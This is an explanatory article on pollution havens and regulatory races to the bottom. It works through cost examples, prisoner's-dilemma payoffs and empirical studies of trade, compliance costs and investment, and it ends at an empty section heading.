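# Pollution havens and regulatory races to the bottom among competing jurisdictions

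## What a pollution haven is, and three claims that are often confused

A pollution haven is a country, state or province that attracts polluting industry because its environmental rules cost firms less than those elsewhere. Economists began to study the possibility in the 1970s, but as Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021) note in *Globalization and the Environment*, it got little attention until the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico were negotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement. Critics expected polluting factories to move to Mexico, worsening its air and eliminating jobs in the two richer countries. Similar fears now shape climate policy. The European Union has a scheme that charges importers for the carbon released in making certain goods, partly so that its own carbon price does not push producers abroad.

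People who disagree about pollution havens are often arguing about different claims. Evidence that a clean-air law closed some foundries does not show that free trade sends foundries to poor countries, and neither finding would show whether governments weaken their laws to keep foundries at home.

### Air as an input that nobody pays for

A steel mill might pay $500 a ton for ore, fuel, labour and equipment. It also uses up clean air, but it pays nothing for that because nobody owns the air downwind or can charge for it. Clean air is an unpriced good, meaning something of value that no one has to pay for using up. If the mill's soot does $20 of harm for each ton of steel, mostly through illness, that harm appears nowhere in the mill's accounts.

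Now suppose one state requires a scrubber, a device that strips pollutants out of exhaust gas, and the state across the river does not. The scrubber costs $7.50 per ton of steel and removes nine-tenths of the soot. A mill under the rule makes a ton for $507.50 and causes $2 of harm, for a total of $509.50. A mill across the river makes it for $500 and causes $20 of harm, for a total of $520. The cleaner mill's steel costs less once harm is counted, but the mill loses the sale because buyers compare only the prices, $507.50 and $500.

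The $7.50 is the mill's compliance cost, meaning whatever a firm spends or forgoes to meet a rule. Economists use the word stringency for how much a jurisdiction's rules require of firms, as officials enforce them and not only as the statute reads. In Copeland and Taylor (2003), in *Trade, Growth and the Environment*, pollution enters the firm's sums as one more input, like coal, with a price $\tau$ that the government sets for each unit released. A firm that minimises its costs then emits

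$$e = \frac{\alpha p}{\tau}$$

per unit of output, where $p$ is the price of the dirty good and $\alpha$ is the share of its value that goes on emission charges. The units are such that a firm making no effort at all has $e = 1$, so $e$ can never go higher. At a given price for steel, doubling the charge halves the emissions per ton. A charge below $\alpha p$ leaves production exactly as dirty as before: the firm pays up and cleans nothing. And with no charge the firm treats air as free, which is where the mill across the river started.

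### The effect, the hypothesis and the race

The *pollution haven effect* is the claim that if a place tightens its environmental rules, its net exports of polluting goods or its inflow of investment in polluting industries will fall, other things equal. Most conventional trade models include this effect, since stricter rules raise producers' costs and higher costs reduce sales.

The *pollution haven hypothesis* is that if countries lower their trade barriers, dirty industry will move from places with strict environmental rules to places with lax ones, because differences in rules outweigh the other reasons for making things in one country rather than another. Copeland (2013), in a set of lecture slides titled *The Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, distinguishes this from the pollution haven effect. The effect is about changing environmental rules while trade barriers stay fixed, whereas the hypothesis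 is about removing trade barriers while environmental rules stay fixed. These two changes can have different results.

A *race to the bottom* is the claim that governments weaken their standards in response to one another until all their jurisdictions are worse off than they would be under a common standard. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor 2004) defines a related idea, *environmental dumping*, as regulation less strict than it would be if governments were not acting strategically toward each other. A race to the bottom is one process that could lead to environmental dumping. Weak rules alone don't prove that either is happening. A poor country may have lax air standards because its residents, at their present incomes, would rather have the wages than cleaner air, and it might choose the same standards if it had no competitors.

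Even specialists use these terms loosely. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, use "Pollution Haven Hypothesis" for the idea that firms move dirty production to poorer countries when rich countries tighten their rules. In Taylor's terms, this is much closer to the pollution haven effect because it starts from a change in the rules, though Copeland's slides do list it as a second version of the hypothesis. Saleem and Gozgor conclude that relocation depends on the industry and is far from automatic, which is reasonable under either meaning. But a reader who wants to know what free trade does to dirty industry still has to check whether a study examined a change in trade or a change in regulation.

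Taylor gives an example of how confusing the pollution haven effect with the pollution haven hypothesis can change the conclusion drawn from a study. Javorcik and Wei (2004) examined 143 firms that had invested, or planned to invest, in 25 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. In many of their regressions, strict rules in a host country deterred investment, but the deterrent was not reliably larger for dirtier industries, and they reported little evidence for the hypothesis. Taylor agreed, but pointed out that their regressions were tests for the effect, and that the deterrence they found was evidence in its favour.

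### From country characteristics to trade and back

Taylor distinguishes the claims by laying out the hypothesis as a chain of causes, each of which a researcher can question separately.

- (a) A country's characteristics, such as its capital, skills and technology, determine its income, and income shapes its environmental regulation. Richer populations generally want cleaner air and can afford to insist on it.
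- (b) Regulation raises production costs, and raises them more in dirty industries than in clean ones.
- (c) Relative costs determine what a country exports and imports, and where firms invest.
- (d) Trade changes what each country produces, and with it pollution, incomes and perhaps world prices.
- (e) New incomes and prices feed back into regulation, and the round repeats until everything settles.

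The pollution haven effect covers links (b) and (c), from a given rule to costs and then to trade. The pollution haven hypothesis requires every link from (a) to (d), and at (c) regulation must outweigh every other influence on cost. The hypothesis also depends on the second half of (b), because a rule that added 1.5 percent to costs in every industry would leave relative costs, and therefore the pattern of trade, unchanged.

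The race to the bottom concerns how governments choose their rules, so Taylor places the work on strategic governments under (a). In a race, officials loosen the rules to improve the trade and investment flows at (c). In the simple version of the chain, the feedback at (e) has the opposite effect, since trade raises incomes and people with higher incomes demand cleaner air. Whether opening to trade tightens or loosens a country's rules therefore depends on which effect is larger, and the diagram does not show this.

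Even the middle links can fail. Copeland gives an example in which a tax on fuel emissions leads energy producers to replace fuel with capital. That capital comes from another industry, which shrinks and lays off workers, and wages fall. An industry that uses a lot of both energy and labour can then end up producing more than before the tax. Link (c) operates only where goods cross borders. In the 2009 data that Copeland and colleagues use, the five dirtiest industries export about 22 percent of their output, against 5 percent for the five cleanest, which is one reason people worry about dirty industry in particular. Electricity, gas and water supply is a large exception. It has the highest carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of any industry in their table but exports only about 2 percent of its output.

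### A strict country that keeps exporting steel

Taylor calls the pollution haven effect "necessary, but not sufficient" for the pollution haven hypothesis, and an example shows why. Suppose a country has 100 steel mills of equal size, with costs spread evenly from $420 to $500 a ton. The average is $460, which is 8 percent below the $500 that steel costs everywhere else. The country owes this advantage to plentiful capital and skilled workers. Under the factor endowment hypothesis, such endowments decide where dirty industry goes. Domestic buyers take the output of 60 mills whatever the price, and the rest is exported.

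The government now imposes the scrubber rule, which adds 1.5 percent to every mill's costs. Any mill that had been making steel for more than about $492.60 now needs more than $500, so it closes or moves. About nine mills do, and exports fall from 40 mills' worth to 31. A 1.5 percent cost increase has cut exports by more than a fifth, which is a sizeable pollution haven effect. Yet the average mill, at $466.90, still undercuts foreign steel by $33, and the country still exports the dirty good.

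The next comparison keeps the rule in force and opens the borders. With closed borders, only the 60 cheapest mills run, because that is all home buyers need. When the borders open, another 31 mills start up because they can sell abroad at $500. Free trade moves steelmaking into the country with the strict rule and out of countries with none, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. On these numbers, the rule would have to add about 6.8 percent to costs before the country stopped exporting steel.

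Evidence about the pollution haven effect can refute the pollution haven hypothesis more easily than it can confirm it. If researchers found no effect anywhere, the hypothesis would be false. Small effects count against it, since other influences on trade will probably outweigh them. Large effects leave it open, because they still have to outweigh capital, skills, technology and distance. Economists have tried to compare these influences, with mixed results. Copeland cites Broner, Bustos and Carvalho (2012), who found that lax pollution rules shaped countries' exports to the United States about as much as their capital and skills did, yet he concludes from the wider literature that productivity and labour costs matter more than environmental policy. Taylor warns that because capital and skilled workers move fairly easily between American counties, a rule that shifts many plants from one county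 to the next may shift far fewer from the United States to Mexico.

Industry that leaves a strict place also does not have to go to the laxest one. Copeland gives an example with four countries, where the strictest also have the best technology. When country B tightens its rules, production moves to A, which is strict, and to C, which has weaker rules. None goes to D, which has the weakest rules, because its technology is too poor for it to compete.

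### Relocation without a race, and a race without relocation

The pollution haven hypothesis only predicts where dirty goods will be produced, although the term can sound like an accusation. In the model from which Copeland and Taylor first derived it, in 1994, dirty industry moves to the poorer country, but there is no environmental dumping and there are gains from trade. The absence of dumping and the gains from trade depend on the assumptions that pollution harms only the country that emits it, that each government charges polluters the full value of that harm, and that no government tries to move world prices in its favour.

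When the charge is wrong, so may be the result. In Copeland and Taylor's later review, the change in a country's welfare when it opens to trade comes down to

$$\text{gains from trade} + (\tau - MD)\,\Delta z,$$

where $MD$ is the harm from one more unit of pollution and $\Delta z$ is the change in the amount of pollution. If mills move in and pay a charge of $20 for soot that does $20 of harm, the last term is zero and the country keeps the whole gain from trade. If they pay $5, it loses $15 on each additional ton of steel's worth of soot, and with enough new mills the loss can exceed the gain. So whether a haven is bad for the people who live in it turns on whether the local rule is too weak for them, and a rule can be weaker than the neighbour's without being too weak.

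A race to the bottom can happen without any mill relocating. If both states on the river had the scrubber rule, one might repeal it to win business and the other to keep its own. Costs would then be equal again, every mill would stay where it was, and trade statistics would not change. Each state would save $7.50 a ton but take on $18 a ton in additional harm, leaving it $10.50 a ton worse off. This can happen even if officials are wrong about the pollution haven effect, because a government that mistakenly believes its mills are about to leave has the same motive to repeal the rule. The absence of relocation is therefore weak evidence against a race, and researchers looking for one have to examine the rules themselves.

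### Local and global pollutants

So far we have assumed that pollution does its harm near its source. That is roughly right for soot, sulphur oxides and river pollution, which Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Online Appendix to Globalization and the Environment*, call local pollutants because they mainly affect the country or region that emits them. But greenhouse gases affect the whole world. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever a factory releases it, although some countries suffer more from climate change than others.

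When a steel mill moves to escape a soot rule, the strict place gets cleaner air and the lax place gets the soot, probably more of it per ton of steel than before. When a mill moves to escape a carbon rule, the strict country loses the mill and gets no climate benefit. If the new mill burns dirtier fuel, the climate is worse off. Economists call the emissions that reappear abroad carbon leakage. Leakage defeats the purpose of a carbon rule, while relocating soot, however unfair, still achieves the local aim of a soot rule.

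Firms also have fewer ways to comply with a carbon rule than with a rule on local pollutants. Scrubbers and similar equipment can cut many local pollutants by 90 percent or more without changing what a plant makes or burns. The 2021 appendix found no affordable equivalent for carbon dioxide, so a plant facing a carbon price has to use less fuel, switch fuels, produce less, or move.

A country can also be strict about one pollutant and lenient about another. Brunel and Levinson (2021), in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, describe the United States as a leader in regulating local air pollution and a laggard on greenhouse gases, so in principle it could lose soot-heavy industry to havens while being a haven for other countries' carbon-heavy industry. There is some evidence of the effect for carbon within companies. *Exporting Pollution*, a study of where multinational firms emit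 carbon dioxide, found that firms with headquarters in strict countries emit in countries with weaker policies, and that tighter rules at home explain most of this, while lenient rules abroad matter much less.

Governments can also weaken rules on a global pollutant by free riding on other countries' cuts, even when they are not competing for industry. When one country cuts its emissions, each additional ton emitted elsewhere does slightly less damage, so other governments have less reason to cut their own. Taylor describes this as the standard result for a shared good such as the climate. It can look like a race to the bottom, since one country tightens its rules and another relaxes them, but it would happen even if factories could not move.

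## The case that competition punishes strict rules and weakens them

On this view, a jurisdiction with strict air pollution rules loses dirty industry to places with weaker ones, and that loss gives its government a reason to weaken its own. The argument about lost industry rests on Copeland and Taylor's 1994 model in *North-South Trade and the Environment*, and it doesn't assume that any government behaves badly.

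### A model in which rules alone drive trade

The model has a rich North and a poor South with equal populations and the same tastes and technology. Northern workers have more skill, so they produce more and earn more. Either country can make any good on a long list ordered from cleanest to dirtiest by $\alpha$, the share of a good's value that goes to emission charges. Software would be near the clean end and cement near the dirty end.

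Each government charges polluters the full harm that one more unit of pollution does to its own residents:

$$\tau = \beta D^{\gamma-1} I$$

Here $D$ is the country's total pollution, $I$ is its national income, $\beta$ measures how much people dislike pollution, and $\gamma$ (which is at least 1) sets how fast the dislike grows as pollution builds up. If two countries have equally dirty air but one has three times the income, the richer country's charge is three times as high.

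When trade opens, each good is made in whichever country can make it more cheaply. The North's high pollution charge barely raises the cost of software but adds a lot to the cost of cement, so the North makes all the goods cleaner than some cut-off and the South makes all the dirtier ones. The North can make the cleaner goods more cheaply because pay per unit of skill settles at a lower level there. Northern workers still earn more, but only because each has more skill to sell.

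To see what happens to world pollution, note that a country's emission charges, $\tau D$, add up to $\theta I$, where $\theta$ is the average $\alpha$ of the goods it makes. Combining this with the formula for the charge gives

$$D^{\gamma} = \frac{\theta}{\beta}$$

and income has dropped out. A richer country produces more, which adds pollution (the scale effect), but it also charges more, which makes each good cleaner (the technique effect). In this model the two cancel exactly. That leaves the mix of goods (the composition effect), and since two countries that don't trade make the same mix, they pollute equally.

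Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the North earns three-quarters of world income. Before trade, each country makes the full range of goods, and emission charges average 14 percent of their value, so in suitable units each country emits 14. With open borders, the North makes the cleanest three-quarters of goods by value, on which charges average 8 percent, and the South makes the dirtiest quarter, on which they average 32 percent. The North then emits 8 and the South 32, raising the world total from 28 to 40. Cement that the North used to make now comes from the South, where the charge is a third as high, so each dollar's worth releases three times the pollution. Copeland and Taylor proved that trade raises the world total whenever the income gap is wide enough to keep the North's charge above the South's.

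They also found that growth in the North raises world pollution while growth in the South lowers it. As the North grows, it takes over the cleanest goods the South had been making. Those goods are dirtier than anything else the North makes, so average production gets dirtier in both countries. When the South grows, it takes over the North's dirtiest goods, and average production gets cleaner in both.

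Both countries still gain from trade, because each government charges for the full harm of pollution. The model leaves out capital, ore and distance. The countries differ only in skill, which affects trade only through these charges, so they trade solely because their charges differ. The model therefore shows what differences in rules would do by themselves, but not whether they outweigh everything else.

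### Why dirty industry is more exposed

A strict rule does more economic harm to a place when buyers can easily turn to a foreign supplier. The five dirtiest industries trade 22 percent of their output, compared with 5 percent for the five cleanest. The pattern extends across all the industries that Copeland and colleagues cover, where a 10 percent higher trade share goes with about 3.6 percent higher emissions per dollar.

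This is partly because services use a lot of labour, which is clean, and sell mostly at home, while manufacturers use more energy and capital. Trade policy adds to the gap because dirty goods tend to face lower tariffs and other trade barriers than clean ones.

Air and water transport, two of the five dirtiest industries, raise the 22 percent average. They trade 31 and 41 percent of their output, largely because they carry other industries' trade, so their figures are a poor guide to whether a cement works would move. The other three industries are oil refining and related fuels, at 23 percent; cement, glass and similar products, at 11; and electricity, gas and water, at 2. These three average about 12 percent, still more than twice the figure for the clean industries.

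Dirty industries also tend to sell to other industries rather than to households. A rule that raises the price of steel therefore raises costs for carmakers too, and some of the lost business may be in industries that pollute very little.

### Two states and one scrubber rule

So far governments have simply accepted the loss of industry. The argument for a race to the bottom is that they won't.

Go back to the two states on the river, now with the scrubber rule in force on both banks. Each state's mills make a million tons of steel a year. Suppose each ton brings its state $50 in wages, taxes and profits, before the cost of the scrubber, that residents would otherwise go without. After the scrubber ($7.50) and the remaining soot ($2), a state with the rule nets $40.50 a ton. A state without it bears the full $20 of soot and nets $30. Suppose also that if only one state drops the rule, half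 of the other state's mills cross the river. The yearly payoffs, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | State B keeps the rule | State B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the rule** | A 40.5, B 40.5 | A 20.25, B 45 |
| **State A drops the rule** | A 45, B 20.25 | A 30, B 30 |

State A does better by dropping its rule whether B keeps its own ($45 million against $40.5 million) or drops it ($30 million against $20.25 million). B faces the same choice, so both states drop the rule and each ends up with $30 million instead of $40.5 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they could have bound themselves to the other move. Saleska and Engel (1998), in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, present it as the theoretical core of the race argument.

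The result depends on how many mills move and on the $50 figure. If a neighbour keeps its rule, a state gains by dropping its own only if more than 35 percent of the neighbour's mills move. In the earlier example with a hundred mills, the same scrubber drove out only about nine. The $50 would be far lower if laid-off steelworkers could find jobs that paid as well, and below $30.50 a state would lose by dropping its rule even if every mill across the river moved in. People who think competition sets standards well, such as the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab and the lawyer Richard Revesz, in effect dispute the $50 figure.

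### Repeated play, many states and drifting soot

Real governments face this choice every year, which makes strict rules easier to sustain. Suppose each state keeps the rule as long as the other does, and drops it permanently after the first breach. A state that drops the rule first gets $45 million that year and $30 million a year afterward, instead of $40.5 million every year. That is worth doing only if it values a dollar next year at less than 30 cents today. Even fairly impatient governments could therefore keep a strict standard without a binding law.

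But this assumes that the neighbour can see a breach. A state can leave the rule on the books and stop sending inspectors. If the neighbour takes three years to notice and respond, the 30 cents becomes 67 cents, and a governor facing an election may well discount the future that heavily. Even with repetition, both states may stay lax, because neither gains by being strict alone if it expects the other to be lax every year.

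Cooperation is harder among more states. If one of 21 states defects and draws 5 percent of the mills from each of the other twenty, it doubles its output and gets $60 million instead of $40.5 million. Each of the others loses about $2 million, which it might blame on a bad year. To punish the defector, it would have to dirty its own air. Even if all twenty did so promptly, defecting would pay for any state that values a dollar next year at less than 65 cents today.

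In the two-state example, if the wind carries half of each state's soot across the river, the payoffs stay the same when both states make the same choice. But a state that drops its rule alone now gets $59.5 million instead of $45 million, and its neighbour gets $5.75 million instead of $20.25 million. If more than about 58 percent of the soot drifts away, a state gains by dropping its rule even if no mill would ever move.

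At that point the problem is that a state can send its pollution to its neighbors, whether or not it is competing for industry. Saleska and Engel distinguish this from the race to the bottom, which can worsen the air even where all the soot stays in the state that produces it. Revesz rejects the race argument but draws the same distinction in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*. The two problems need different remedies, because a treaty on drifting smoke would do nothing about a race over local soot.

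### Weak rules as a hidden export subsidy

A government can have a reason to weaken its rules even when no factory can move. In the early 1990s several economists worked this out for industries with only a few large firms.

Suppose two chemical firms in different countries sell all their output to a third country. The price in dollars per ton is 100 minus their combined output in thousands of tons. Each firm chooses its output based on what it expects the other to make, which economists call Cournot competition. With costs of $40 a ton, each makes 20,000 tons and earns $400,000. A pollution rule limits the harm to $2 a ton, so each country nets $360,000.

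One government then drops the rule, which saves its firm $3 a ton but adds $3.50 a ton in pollution damage. The firm expands to 22,000 tons, and its rival, expecting a lower price, cuts back to 19,000. The first country's profits rise by $84,000 and its pollution damage by $81,000, so it gains $3,000 even though the rule prevented more damage per ton than it cost. The other country's profits minus damage fall to $323,000. Its government can limit the loss by dropping its own rule, which brings both countries to $325,500, well below where they started. The buyers in the third country get cheaper chemicals.

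Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, showed that governments can have an incentive to help a domestic firm compete by setting weak environmental standards. He called a standard weak when cutting one more unit of pollution would cost less than the harm it does. He added that a subsidy for exports or research would help the firm more efficiently. Michael Rauscher, in *On Ecological Dumping* (1994), argued that lax rules, unlike other subsidies, harm society through pollution. But trade agreements restrict export subsidies, so a government may weaken its environmental standards instead.

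A more serious problem is that the result can reverse. If firms compete by setting prices, a strict rule raises the home firm's costs and commits it to a higher price. The foreign firm responds by raising its own price, and both earn more. Ulph (1994), in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, found that governments in this setting make their rules too strict. If the firms also invest strategically in research, the distortion shrinks, and governments that use emission taxes set them too low. Predicting whether a government will make its rules too strict or too lax therefore requires knowing how firms in that industry compete and who else is acting strategically.

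### The argument for a federal floor

American legal scholars have used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that environmental law should be national. States that can't trust one another to stay strict can agree, through Congress, on a minimum that binds them all. The Clean Water Act, for example, forbids states to enforce standards weaker than the federal ones but generally lets them set stricter ones. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, compares a state acting alone to a business that regulates itself while its competitors do nothing.

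Scholars differ on why competition fails. Daniel Esty argued in 1996 that states act strategically and that the market in which they compete for firms is far from perfect. Peter Swire argued the same year that the market failures that make pollution a problem already contradict the assumptions of the models in which competition works well. Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, concluded that there is a race and that it justifies federal law on efficiency grounds, although she would prefer that groups of neighbouring states, rather than Washington, set the standards.

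Saleska and Engel complain that Revesz chose a model in which competition works and never argued that it fits the real world better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to the table above. They claim only that a substantial minority of states relax their standards to attract industry, even though most studies find that this does little for a state's economy. If so, the table doesn't describe those states, because a state that drops its rule and attracts no mills just gets dirtier air. The race they describe depends on officials overestimating how many mills will move.

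### What the view predicts

People who hold this view are committed to several things that evidence could contradict:

- When one place tightens its rules, its net exports of dirty goods or its dirty investment should fall. The fall should be largest where compliance is expensive and goods travel easily, so larger for refined oil than for electricity.
- When trade barriers come down, rich countries should shift toward clean goods and import more of their dirty ones from poorer countries, and world pollution should rise. A rich, strict country that went on exporting steel and chemicals would count against this.
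- Governments should respond to each other. When one weakens a standard its rivals should follow, and industries that sell abroad should get easier treatment than equally dirty ones that sell only at home.
- Where a federal minimum exists, most states should sit at it. If many go well beyond it of their own accord, competition is not pushing very hard.
- Weakening should show up more in inspections and permits than in statutes, since rivals find it harder to see.

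## The case that environmental costs are too small to move much industry

Economists who doubt that pollution havens matter usually accept that stricter rules raise firms' costs. But they argue that the increase is small compared with other cost differences between places, and that polluting factories are unusually hard to move.

### What firms pay to comply

In 1991, American manufacturers spent $17.9 billion (in 1992 dollars) running their pollution controls and paying for sewage and waste services. That was 0.62 percent of the value of the goods they shipped. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used a federal survey to show how the burden varied:

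| Industry | Running cost of pollution control, % of shipments | Pollution control, % of new capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum and coal products | 1.80 | 24.8 |
| Primary metals | 1.51 | 11.5 |
| Chemicals | 1.38 | 12.9 |
| Paper | 1.27 | 13.7 |
| Fabricated metal products | 0.54 | 4.4 |
| Machinery, except electrical | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Printing and publishing | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| All manufacturing | 0.62 | 7.5 |

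Even with all of that year's capital spending on controls added to running costs, the total was only 2.7 percent of shipments in petroleum and 0.9 percent across manufacturing. The costs are a larger share of value added, which excludes the materials a firm buys. If a refinery spent 80 cents of every dollar it earned on crude oil and other purchases, a cost of 1.8 percent of shipments would be 9 percent of value added.

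Newer estimates are similar in size. Shapiro (2025), in *Institutions, Comparative Advantage, and the Environment*, estimates that environmental regulation raises costs for the dirtiest industries by up to a few percent. Surveys of spending can miss costs such as managers' time and disrupted production, so some economists look at output instead. Greenstone, List and Syverson, in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, studied American counties with nonattainment status, where the air fails a federal standard and polluters face stricter rules. Polluting plants that survived there got about 2.6 percent less output from the same inputs.

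A firm that moves saves only the difference in environmental costs between the two places. In 1990 the United States spent 1.4 percent of its national output on pollution control, against 1.5 percent in Britain and 1.6 percent in West Germany, so moving to either would probably have saved an American firm little. Poorer countries generally had weaker rules, but Jaffe and colleagues called international differences in environmental costs trivial compared with differences in labour costs and productivity.

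Tariffs also vary more than compliance costs do. In Shapiro's data, their trade-weighted standard deviation (the typical gap from the average) is 9 percentage points. Energy matters most to the industries with the highest compliance costs. Grether and de Melo (2004), in *Globalization and Dirty Industries*, cite American figures showing that the five dirtiest manufacturing industries are three times as energy-intensive as the five cleanest. If energy makes up a fifth of a plant's costs, a 10 percent discount on energy cuts those costs by 2 percent, more than American refineries spent on running their pollution controls.

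### Why a saving can leave a factory where it is

Take the steel mill again, with costs of $500 a ton and a scrubber rule that adds $7.50. Suppose $90 of the $500 pays for equipment that the owner has already bought and can't resell, and that shipping steel home from a country without the rule costs $25 a ton. If the owner stays, each ton takes another $417.50 of spending. If the owner rebuilds abroad, each ton costs $525, because the new mill needs new equipment and its steel has to travel. With other costs equal, moving an existing plant pays only if

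$$c > k + s$$

where $c$ is the compliance cost per ton, $k$ the cost of new equipment and $s$ the cost of shipping. For this mill the rule would have to cost more than $115 a ton.

When equipment wears out, the firm must replace it wherever it operates, so $k$ drops out and the condition becomes $c > s$, a threshold of $25 a ton. A rule therefore mostly affects where firms build new plants, and it can take decades to change where an industry is located. In the United States, many rules exempt older plants, which gives owners a further reason to keep them running.

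Shipping costs seem to restrict trade in dirty goods more than in clean ones. Grether and de Melo studied data for 52 countries from 1981 to 1998 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. They detected no effect from differences between countries' environmental rules. A later column on VoxEU, an economics website, gives a distance coefficient one-third higher for polluting industries than for other manufacturing. If doubling the distance cut trade in ordinary manufactures by half, it would cut trade in dirty ones by about 60 percent.

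Dirty industries trade more of their output than clean ones across the whole economy, but many of the clean ones are services. Dirty factories have more reason than other factories to stay close to their customers, because most make intermediate goods such as steel and cement, which other firms use in bulk.

Nearby suppliers and workers also keep plants where they are. A firm that locates among similar firms has access to trained staff, specialised suppliers and existing infrastructure. The economist Timothy Bartik found that new American plants tended to go to states that already had a lot of manufacturing. Some industries also need to be near natural resources, as paper mills in Finland and copper smelters in Chile do.

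In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier asked whether industries' immobility explains why earlier researchers had found little effect of environmental regulation on trade. They compared American trade and abatement costs across manufacturing industries, and measured each industry's mobility by its transport costs, fixed plant costs and tendency to cluster. For most industries, abatement was a small part of total cost and had no visible relation to trade. The industries that spent the most on abatement were also the least able to move.

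### The pull of capital

The factor endowment hypothesis implies that dirty industry can concentrate even in countries with strict environmental rules. According to figures that Grether and de Melo cite, the five dirtiest industries use twice as much capital per dollar of output as the five cleanest and are 40 percent less labour-intensive. Rich countries have more capital per worker, so they should have an advantage in steel, chemicals and paper.

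Rich countries usually have both strict regulation and plentiful capital, so the two hypotheses predict opposite results when these countries open to trade. Werner Antweiler, Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor used this difference to test them in *Is Free Trade Good for the Environment?* (2001). Their data were sulphur dioxide readings from the air of cities around the world. They allowed the effect of openness on pollution to vary with a country's income and its capital per worker relative to other countries'. Trade had only a small effect on concentrations through the mix of goods that countries made, and a larger one through output and income. If trade raised output and income by 1 percent, concentrations fell by about 1 percent, because the cleaner techniques that came with higher income more than offset the extra production.

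A small shift in the mix of goods could mean that the pull of capital and the pull of lax rules are both weak, or that both are strong and cancel out. Grether, Mathys and de Melo (2012), in *Unravelling the worldwide pollution haven effect*, tried to estimate the two effects separately. They calculated how much pollution came from making the goods that 48 countries imported in 1987, covering 79 industries and ten pollutants. The rich countries had about $89,000 of capital per worker and the poor ones about $10,000. They measured the strictness of each country's rules by the amount of lead it allowed in petrol, which was more than twice as high in the poor group.

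Strict environmental rules raised the pollution content of rich countries' imports, as the pollution haven view predicts, and abundant capital lowered it. Both effects were small compared with the usual causes of trade, such as distance, partly because only about a tenth of trade was between the rich and poor groups of countries. The estimates make the strong assumption that each industry releases as much pollution per worker everywhere as it does in the United States. When Grether and colleagues dropped this assumption for sulphur dioxide, the one pollutant with data for many countries, the conclusion held.

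### Courts, banks and the pattern of dirty trade

Shapiro argues that clean industries need good institutions more than dirty industries do, so countries with weak institutions end up with the dirty industries. His explanation doesn't depend on environmental rules or capital.

One of his examples compares makers of hydraulic pumps, a clean industry, with makers of plasterboard, a dirty one. A pump maker buys custom parts under contracts with particular suppliers and needs courts that will enforce them. A plasterboard maker buys coal, stone and paperboard from many sellers at published prices. The pump maker has few buildings and machines to offer as collateral, so it can borrow only where the financial system is good at lending without it. Its sales also swing more from year to year, which makes it costly to operate where hiring and firing are difficult.

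Shapiro ranked about 350 American manufacturing industries by how little air and water pollution they released per dollar of sales. The ranking accounted for about a third of the variation in how much industries relied on financial institutions and a quarter in how much they relied on courts. It accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in reliance on flexible labour markets, so the argument is much weaker there.

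He then examined exports from 134 countries. When he considered environmental rules alone, stricter rules were associated with cleaner exports. For an industry one standard deviation cleaner than average, rules one standard deviation stricter were associated with log exports 0.048 standard deviations higher. When he added institutions, capital, skills and tariffs, the estimate for rules fell to 0.008, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the estimate for institutions was 0.038. For such a clean industry, improving institutions by one standard deviation raised exports about as much as cutting the tariffs on its goods by 4 to 7 percentage points.

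A country with weak courts and banks may export plasterboard and cement because those weaknesses put it at a disadvantage in making goods such as pumps. Such a country often has lax pollution rules too, so observers may mistake it for a pollution haven. Shapiro estimates that raising Latin America's institutions to North American quality would cut the region's pollution by up to 20 percent, even with no change in environmental law, because dirty industry would move elsewhere.

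Still, this does not show that environmental rules have no effect. Countries with good courts tend to have strict rules, so a regression can attribute the effect of one to the other. In another version of the test, which matched institutions to the industries that most depend on them, the effect of environmental rules shrank by about half but remained distinguishable from zero. Shapiro describes the two influences as comparable in importance.

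### Foreign investors in supposed havens

If firms leave strict countries to save on pollution abatement, their investments abroad should be concentrated in the industries with the most to save. Gunnar Eskeland and Ann Harrison tested this in Mexico, Morocco, Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire, using American abatement costs to identify those industries. According to Grether and de Melo's summary of the 2003 study, they found weak evidence that some foreign investment went to industries with heavy air pollution, and no evidence that investors were trying to avoid abatement costs. Foreign-owned firms also used cleaner fuel than domestic ones.

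One possible reason is that a multinational finds it easier to run similar equipment everywhere than to design a dirtier plant for each lax country. Jaffe and colleagues mention press reports that multinationals install controls abroad even where the law doesn't require them, to satisfy shareholders and protect their reputations, but treat this as unproven. Eskeland and Harrison's fuel data fit the idea, though the same pattern could appear because the plants are newer, even if the companies had no such policy.

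Investment totals also don't suggest that industry moved abroad to escape American rules as they tightened. Between 1973 and 1985, the chemical and mineral industries' share of American manufacturers' foreign investment rose only from 25.7 to 26.5 percent. Over the same period, the share of the chemical industry's foreign investment that went to developing countries fell, while the share for manufacturers as a whole rose.

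An early study by Charles Kolstad and Yuqing Xing pointed the other way. They found that American chemical firms invested more in countries that released more sulphur dioxide per dollar of output, and they took high emissions as a sign of lax rules. Jaffe and colleagues replied that the investment might have caused the emissions.

David Wheeler and Ashoka Mody found that multinationals chose countries mainly for labour costs, access to markets and existing industry, and that corporate tax rates made little or no difference. If taxes don't affect that choice, environmental costs of similar size probably don't either. Within the United States, however, Bartik found that raising a state's corporate tax rate by a tenth, for example from 5 to 5.5 percent, reduced the number of new plants by 2 to 3 percent. A modest cost may therefore lead a firm to build in a different state but not in a different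 country.

### Two reviews, two decades apart

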